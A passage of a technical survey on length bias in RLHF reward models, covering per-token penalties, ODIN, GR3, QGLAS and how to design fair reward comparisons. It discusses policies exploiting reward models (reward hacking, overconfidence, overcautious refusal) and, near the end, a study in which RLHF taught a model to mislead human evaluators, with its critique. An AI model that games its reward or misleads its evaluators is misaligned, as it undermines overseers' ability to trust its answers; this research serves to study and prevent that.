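Results under PPO are mixed. Li and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.001 per token while training two Llama policies. One averaged 1.5 points below their baseline on nine benchmarks, and its accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems was 76.0%, compared with 83.9% for the baseline. The other averaged 0.9 points above the baseline.

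A length penalty can also lower a model's score by more than reinforcement learning raised it. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model with a rubric reward, which raised its score on the benchmark CL-bench from 22.8 to 24.6. The paper then added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and reduced the reward to zero at 16,000. The score fell to 20.9, lower than before reinforcement learning. Reasoning in that run averaged only 4,012 tokens, so the policy probably shortened its reasoning even on many questions where the penalty did not apply.

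In early GRPO experiments for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), rubric rewards made the model's plans much longer. The researchers then penalized any final plan that exceeded a strict length limit, without limiting the model's reasoning. A single limit is still a poor fit if some plans need much more space than others.

### Separate scores for quality and length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to remove the bias while the reward model is learning. The network has two output layers, one for a quality score r_Q and one for a length score r_L. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, and a second loss separates them:

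$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r_Q,L)\big|-\rho(r_L,L)$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a training batch. Minimizing this loss makes the length score correlate with length and moves the quality score's correlation with length towards zero. A third loss keeps the two layers' weights orthogonal. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

Chen and colleagues trained this model on 22,065 human comparisons of assistant answers. On test pairs, its quality score had a correlation with length of −0.03, much weaker than an ordinary reward model's, and its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

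The accuracy figures also show that some length bias survived. When people had chosen the longer answer, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. When they had chosen the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than chance. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so the corrected model must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. One possible reason the bias survived is that the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while each comparison involves only one prompt.

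Chen and colleagues then trained Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged about 220 tokens, with PPO and with a simpler algorithm called ReMax. They tried many settings and compared the best GPT-4 ratings at each average length. Above 210 tokens, policies trained with *ODIN* did better than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary reward included a fixed penalty per token. Eight student raters also favored the *ODIN* policies when comparing answers of similar average length. The correction therefore improved quality at a given length but did not necessarily stop answers from getting longer, since some of the best policies averaged 245 or 260 tokens.

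### Removing the information about length

Correlation captures only straight-line relationships. In December 2025, Li and colleagues replaced it with mutual information, written I, which is zero only if knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. Their objective for the reward model is

$$\max\;\; I(\text{preference};\,x,y,\bar y)\;-\;\lambda\, I(\text{preference};\,b)$$

where y and ȳ are the two answers and b records whether the chosen one is longer. Maximizing the first term amounts to ordinary Bradley-Terry training. For the second, a small classifier q tries to guess b from H, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. The reward model pays a penalty proportional to

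$$\hat I=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid H_i)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j\mid H_i)\Big]$$

This is how much better the classifier predicts a pair's true label than it predicts labels drawn at random from the batch of B pairs. The classifier keeps learning to predict the labels, while the reward model learns representations that make them harder to predict.

The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, but the policy improved. After PPO, its answers on ArenaHard were 10% shorter than the baseline's and won 54.3% of comparisons with them. Its average score on the nine benchmarks was 66.2, against 62.8 for the baseline. About three quarters of that gain came from one test, TriviaQA, so the evidence for a broad improvement is weaker than the average suggests. Still, these results are good evidence that PPO with a reward model trained on pairs can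 shorten answers without an overall loss of quality.

### Biases that replace length

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction can pass a test on a fixed set of answers and still fail in use. They examined a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

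Their main experiment used a fixed penalty per token. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork preference reward model, four times at each penalty level.

| Measure | Before GRPO | No charge | 0.04 per token | 0.08 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
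| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the per-token penalty redirected training from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and a per-token penalty adds to the incentive to drop hedges.

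However, stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15, so most of the extra calibration error came from wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues also did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the increase. The larger length penalty made answers shorter than before training, so some of the damage may have come from too strong a penalty. With the smaller penalty, answers stayed close to their original length and the changes were less certain.

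A similar problem appeared under PPO. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Miao and colleagues in which three policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training. The policies' remaining fault was overcautious refusal, which a length penalty does not discourage.

### Scaling the reward by relative length

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* introduces group relative reward rescaling (GR3), which multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it:

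$$R'=R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt. If an answer's reward is close to zero, shortening the answer gains almost nothing, so the policy cannot make up for poor quality with brevity. Comparing lengths within a prompt also allows longer answers to difficult questions.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO against a Skywork preference reward model and tested them on ArenaHard.

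| Policy | Starting model: tokens (score) | Ordinary GRPO: tokens (score) | GRPO with GR3: tokens (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,139 (66.6) | 2,374 (85.8) | 1,377 (85.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,171 (77.2) | 2,343 (90.6) | 1,178 (92.8) |

With GR3, the larger model's answers stayed almost the same length as before training and scored higher than under ordinary GRPO. Both runs used the same preference reward model, so the gain in quality did not depend on longer answers.

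The researchers also tested fixed length limits on mathematical reasoning. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, accuracy on the difficult AIME 2024 problems was 32.5%, compared with 41.0% under ordinary GRPO and 44.0% with GR3. On the easier MATH500 problems, the limit lowered accuracy by less than one point.

GR3 can still penalize necessary detail. The table shows its effect on three answers scored with the egg rubric, with α = 0.33 and an average length of 25 words.

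| Answer | Words | Rubric reward | Reward after GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Complete, without padding | 25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Padded | 40 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The complete answer gets the highest reward, and the short one now scores higher than the padded one. But if a complete answer needs 40 words and the only other answer in the group is the short one, the average is again 25 words. The complete answer's reward then falls to 0.65, below the short answer's 0.68, so GRPO would discourage the better answer.

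The researchers reduce this risk by choosing an α small enough that a top-scoring answer of average length nearly always earns at least the group's average reward. This choice does not protect answers that need to be longer than average. When they set α to 1, responses became much shorter and were only slightly better than the starting model's.

### Quality first, then length

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how often GR3 changes the sign of an answer's advantage, which makes training discourage an answer it would have reinforced, or the reverse. This happened to 5.1% of answers scored by a preference reward model and 18.6% of those scored by a rubric judge. When they trained with GR3 but ignored the reversed updates, the policy kept 87% instead of 75.5% of the quality gain from reinforcement learning, at about the same length.

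Their own method, QGLAS, prevents reversals by calculating the advantage A from quality alone and only then adding a bonus for brevity:

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda_g h_i$$

The term h is above zero only if the answer has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average positive-advantage answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is half that average length. The weight λ_g is larger when the good answers are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better. In the two-answer egg example, only the 40-word answer has a positive advantage, so the short answer gets no bonus.

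Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GSPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several answers to each prompt. The starting model averaged 3,792 tokens and scored 20.5 across three benchmarks.

| Reward | Without length control: tokens (score) | With QGLAS: tokens (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork preference reward model | 4,207 (32.0) | 2,845 (32.3) |
| Rubric judge | 4,125 (27.0) | 2,960 (27.0) |
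| Judge giving one overall score | 4,248 (24.5) | 3,016 (24.5) |

QGLAS cut length by 28% to 32% with almost no change in average score. Stronger settings lowered quality. With the preference reward model, responses that were 46% shorter kept only 74% of the gain. The length counts include the model's reasoning, so some of the reduction may be in text that readers never see.

The middle column also compares the two reward types on the same starting policy, prompts and optimizer. Without length control, responses grew by 11% with the preference reward model and 9% with the rubric judge. The difference of 82 tokens is about as large as the variation between repeated runs with the preference reward model, so it is not evidence that one reward leads to longer responses than the other. The rubric judge was also a different, larger model than the preference reward model, and the optimizer was not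 PPO.

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, use a related safeguard when a judge compares pairs of role-playing answers. They multiply each winner's reward by the length of the shortest winner divided by the winner's own length, and give each loser a fixed negative reward. Every winner's reward is therefore positive, while the group's average is zero or lower, so length alone cannot make training discourage a winner. (They also add a reward for diversity, which could.)

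### Applying the corrections to a rubric

| Correction | Use with a rubric reward | Optimizers tested | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge per token | Yes, if scaled to the rubric's range | PPO, GRPO, ReMax | From 0.9 points higher to 1.5 lower in Li and colleagues' tests; TriviaQA accuracy down 15 points in Lamparth and colleagues' |
| Separate quality and length scores | Only if a trained network gives the score | PPO, ReMax | Reward model 0.9 points less accurate; better answers at equal length |
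| Removing information about length | Only if a trained network gives the score | PPO, DPO | Higher average score |
| GR3 | Yes, if no reward is negative | GRPO, GSPO | No loss in its developers' chat tests; about a quarter of the gain lost in Weng and colleagues' |
| QGLAS | Yes, tested with a rubric judge | GSPO | Almost none at about 30% shorter; about a quarter of the gain lost at 46% |

GR3 and QGLAS compare several answers to the same prompt, but ordinary PPO needs only one. A developer using PPO would have to sample more answers per prompt or, for GR3, estimate a typical length from another source, such as the starting policy's answers.

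Shortening answers cannot fix a rubric reward that gives too little credit for the most important content, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed by halving the response limit. In that paper, a policy trained on the usual weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. A policy trained with grouped criteria and failure clauses answered in 5,300 characters and met both. Under the weighted sum, a stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the policy had stopped learning.

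## What a comparison on one task can and cannot show

Researchers who compare the two rewards under PPO must hold everything else constant to isolate the effect of the reward type. Even if they do, a comparison on one task, such as answering medical questions, would not show whether the effect is the same on other tasks.

### Setting up a fair test

Each step below removes another explanation for a difference in length.

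| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Same prompts and starting policy | One run had prompts that need longer answers, or a policy with more room to lengthen them |
| 2. Same annotators, judging the same answers | The people behind one reward liked brevity more |
| 3. Same optimizer and training code | Length normalization, token limits or the handling of unfinished answers differed |
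| 4. Judges of comparable capacity, with the same information | One judge was better at recognizing padding |
| 5. Rewards on a common scale | The KL penalty was weaker for one reward |
| 6. Results compared at equal KL distance | One policy had moved further from its starting point |
| 7. Quality ratings from people or models that supplied neither reward | The evaluator shared one reward's taste for length |

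The starting policy can strongly affect how much answers lengthen during training. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the median answer length, averaged over the test datasets, rose by 134% for Qwen3.5-2B and by 18% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after ordinary rubric training with GRPO. If one reward had been tested on the Qwen model and the other on the Llama model, the starting policies alone could have produced a large difference in length.

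For the second step, each annotator would choose the better answer in a pair and mark which criteria each answer meets. Half should choose before marking the criteria, because working through a rubric may change which answer a person prefers.

The reward model and the verifier should start from the same pretrained network and receive the same material. If only the verifier receives a reference answer, a difference in length may come from the reference rather than the rubric.

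### A common scale and equal KL distance

The strength of a given β depends on the spread of the reward model's scores, which varies even between models trained by the same recipe. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, and the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 1.4 for the middle size to 1.9 for the largest.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores after training so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled them to make different models comparable. A test of length has to rescale the rewards before training, or the same KL coefficient β will have a different strength relative to the reward in each run. Researchers running such a test could score several of the starting policy's answers to each prompt, then divide each reward by its typical standard deviation within a prompt.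 The rubric reward would still have an upper limit, as it should, because that limit is part of what the test compares.

Two policies can still move different distances from the start in the same number of steps. Gao and colleagues measured this with PPO, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, roughly following

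$$R(d)=d\,(u-v\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where u and v are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(u/v − 1). If u/v is 3 for one reward, its policy is best at a KL divergence of about 55. If u/v is 2.5 for the other, the best point is about 20. At a divergence of 35, one policy would still be improving while the other was already getting worse.

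The researchers should therefore save versions of each policy during training and compare lengths at several distances. Gao and colleagues found that changing the KL penalty in their runs did not change the gold score at a given distance, which is a reason to match runs on distance rather than on β. They also warn against using KL to compare different optimizers, so this step depends on the third.

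Some evidence suggests that distance also affects length bias. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies DPO and related methods, found that policies with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Matching on distance is imperfect, however, because divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. A policy that writes longer answers therefore tends to reach a given distance sooner.

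### Rating the answers independently

The evaluation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a good example to follow for the quality ratings. Its judge receives the prompt and two anonymous answers, but no rubric, and its criteria include usefulness, relevance, and unnecessary verbosity. It compares each pair in both orders, and a win counts only if the two verdicts agree. Because the judge is a language model, a test of verbosity should also ask human readers which sentences they would remove.

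The same paper regenerated both policies' answers with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which caps the answers' length but does not make them equally long. Huang and colleagues instead grouped summaries by their length relative to a human-written one. PPO's summaries beat the starting model's at every relative length, so their advantage did not come only from being longer.

### Separating the reward type from the labels

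A fair test with one set of labels can still mislead. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, a policy trained with the preference reward might write longer answers because of those labels, because of how a preference model learns, or both. Training each reward model on two sets of labels would separate these causes.

In one training set, the longer answer wins 60% of the time and tends to pass more criteria. In the other, the researchers select answers so that neither the choices nor the criterion verdicts correlate with length. The preference model trains on the choices and the verifier on the verdicts. The two sets should be the same size, because balancing usually means discarding pairs, and a reward model trained on fewer pairs may be worse for that reason alone.

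The table shows four patterns that the experiment might produce. The numbers are invented increases in average length, in tokens.

| Preference, length-correlated labels | Preference, balanced labels | Rubric, length-correlated labels | Rubric, balanced labels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 80 | 10 | The labels |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | The preference reward |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | The rubric reward |
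| 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Biased labels, but only with a preference reward |

The last pattern would matter most to a developer, because it would mean that a rubric protects against biased labels but offers no advantage in length once the labels are balanced. Its size is the effect of the labels under the preference reward (70 tokens) minus their effect under the rubric reward (0 tokens).

The third pattern is also plausible if nearly all the rubric's items are presence criteria. It would then be evidence about that particular rubric as much as about rubrics in general, so the researchers would need to repeat those runs with a rubric that gives more weight to leaving things out.

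### Four runs of each kind

Two PPO runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different average answer lengths, because the seed affects the order of the prompts and which answers the policy samples.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 210 | 250 | 190 | 230 | 220 | 25.8 |
| Preference | 240 | 300 | 220 | 280 | 260 | 36.5 |

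Answers average 40 tokens longer under the preference reward. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{25.8^2}{4}+\frac{36.5^2}{4}}\approx 22.4$$

Welch's test, a version of the t-test that allows the two groups to have different spreads, gives about 5.4 degrees of freedom here. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends 2.52 standard errors, or about 56 tokens, on each side of the estimate, from −16 to 96 tokens. The data are compatible with a preference reward that makes answers much longer and with one that makes them slightly shorter, so they don't show that the rewards are equivalent. If the true difference were 40 tokens and runs varied this much, the researchers would need about 11 runs with each reward for an 80% chance of detecting it.

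With four runs in each cell of the two-by-two design and a similar spread, the interval for the average effect of reward type would extend about 34 tokens on each side. The interval for the difference between the two label effects would extend about 69 tokens on each side, so the 70-token difference in the last pattern would be barely detectable.

### Why thousands of prompts do not help

Suppose the researchers had trained only one policy with each reward and tested both on 2,000 prompts. If answer lengths had a standard deviation of 100 tokens across prompts, the interval for the difference between the policies would extend only about 6 tokens on each side.

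Researchers who compared the first run of each kind would report that the preference reward makes answers 30 tokens longer, with an interval of 24 to 36. If they compared the second rubric run with the third preference run, they would report that it makes answers 30 tokens shorter, with an interval of −36 to −24. Each interval is correct for the two policies tested, but neither includes the variation between runs. The rubric policy's answers are longer in three of the 16 possible pairings.

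Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found this problem in real training runs. They used GRPO to train a model to decide when to speak in a group conversation, with three runs for each of two rewards, and measured how much its decisions depended on its written reasoning. In the three runs that rewarded only accuracy, the measure was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Each result was statistically significant across the test items, even though one had the opposite sign. They conclude that comparisons between rewards should treat the training run, not the test item, as the unit of evidence.

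PPO results can vary just as much between runs. Two of Huang and colleagues' four runs with their smallest model over-optimized the reward so badly that a GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the difference between two rubric rewards on a science test was −3.5 points with one seed, −5.6 with another and +6.6 with a third.

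Fewer runs can be enough if the effect is large. *MLToolBench* (2026) compared two ways of training agents for machine learning work, with three runs each. On familiar types of task, one method succeeded 68.0% to 69.2% of the time and the other 46.8% to 48.8%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single run for results like training speed, where repeated measurements can bound the error, but not for a small gain from reinforcement learning. A 40-token change in length is also an effect of training, so it needs repeated runs.

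Changing only the seed may not capture all the variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error researchers usually quote. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three draws of training data with eight seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and unexplained differences between runs.

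A test of the two rewards should therefore collect several sets of labels, not just rerun PPO on one set. If each set trains one reward of each type, the two resulting policies form a pair, which allows a more precise analysis. If the researchers in the example had paired their runs this way, the differences would have been 30, 50, 30 and 50 tokens, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 58. They would have needed to plan the pairing before training, because afterwards they could choose pairs that gave a favourable result.

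### From one task to others

A careful result on one task can disprove a universal claim. For example, if rubric training makes medical answers longer and readers find the extra text useless, then rubrics do not always prevent verbosity. But the size and even the direction of the effect may differ on other tasks.

Singhal and colleagues' PPO recipe lengthened answers by 27% on one dataset and by 130% on another, partly because the answers had different amounts of room below the token limit. Even a single trained policy can lengthen its answers by different amounts on different sets of prompts, as one did in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

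In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how well reward models and prompted judges adapt to what a user wants. They wrote four answers to each question in different styles, including terse and verbose ones, and then wrote, for each answer, a prompt that made it the best choice. The percentages below show how often a judge preferred the right answer in a pair. Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model, either ranked all four answers together or scored each one alone.

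| Domain | Average answer (tokens) | Skywork preference reward model (8B) | Qwen3-235B, ranking together | Qwen3-235B, scoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 775 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 63.6% |
| Writing | 1,454 | 67.7% | 65.6% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning | 512 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 54.3% |
| Safety | 412 | 73.2% | 70.7% | 63.3% |

A researcher who tested only reasoning would conclude that the large model was the better judge when it ranked answers together, but results in the other three domains would suggest the reverse. The wording of the request also affects the rankings. When Zhou and Li worded the same request three ways, the Skywork model ranked the four answers in the same order 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

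The differences in length would also affect a PPO experiment. A 1,024-token limit would cut off the average writing answer but leave room for the average safety answer to more than double. The same reward could then appear to cause no growth in length in one domain and a lot in the other.

Zhou and Li did not train any policies, and their prompted judges did not use a rubric written for each question. Their results show that the ranking of judges changes with the domain, but they do not show how long a policy's answers would become. How well a rubric fits probably varies at least as much, since it is easier to list the facts a medical answer needs than the qualities of a good story.

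### When the setup changes the meaning of a result

A dispute about a more serious effect of PPO than verbosity, misleading human evaluators, shows how much results can depend on details of the setup. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach used for InstructGPT, to train Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. In one experiment, they used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. After PPO, people judged the model's answers correct 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy hardly improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers after training, up from 46.7% before.

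Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

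Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. PPO now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after PPO in the original experiment. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain. But even without the full story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts must have prevented that decline. They did not test those two changes separately.

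Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers consider the missing information part of the design, because people who check answers under time pressure also have limited information. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the judge sees, but it is less convincing for the policy, which could not learn to answer correctly without the relevant part of the story. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three setups. They also did not repeat the study with human readers, so they have not shown that people would be misled less often after the changes.

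*Position* (Gupta, Nutter et al., 2026) argues that weak experimental design often leads researchers to overinterpret this kind of model behavior.

In the programming experiment from the same dispute, Wen and colleagues found that programs became less readable after PPO. Chandna and colleagues point out that the experiment's code limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have led the policy to write denser programs to fit. They did not retrain the policy with a higher limit, so it is unclear whether the reward or the token limit made the programs harder to read.
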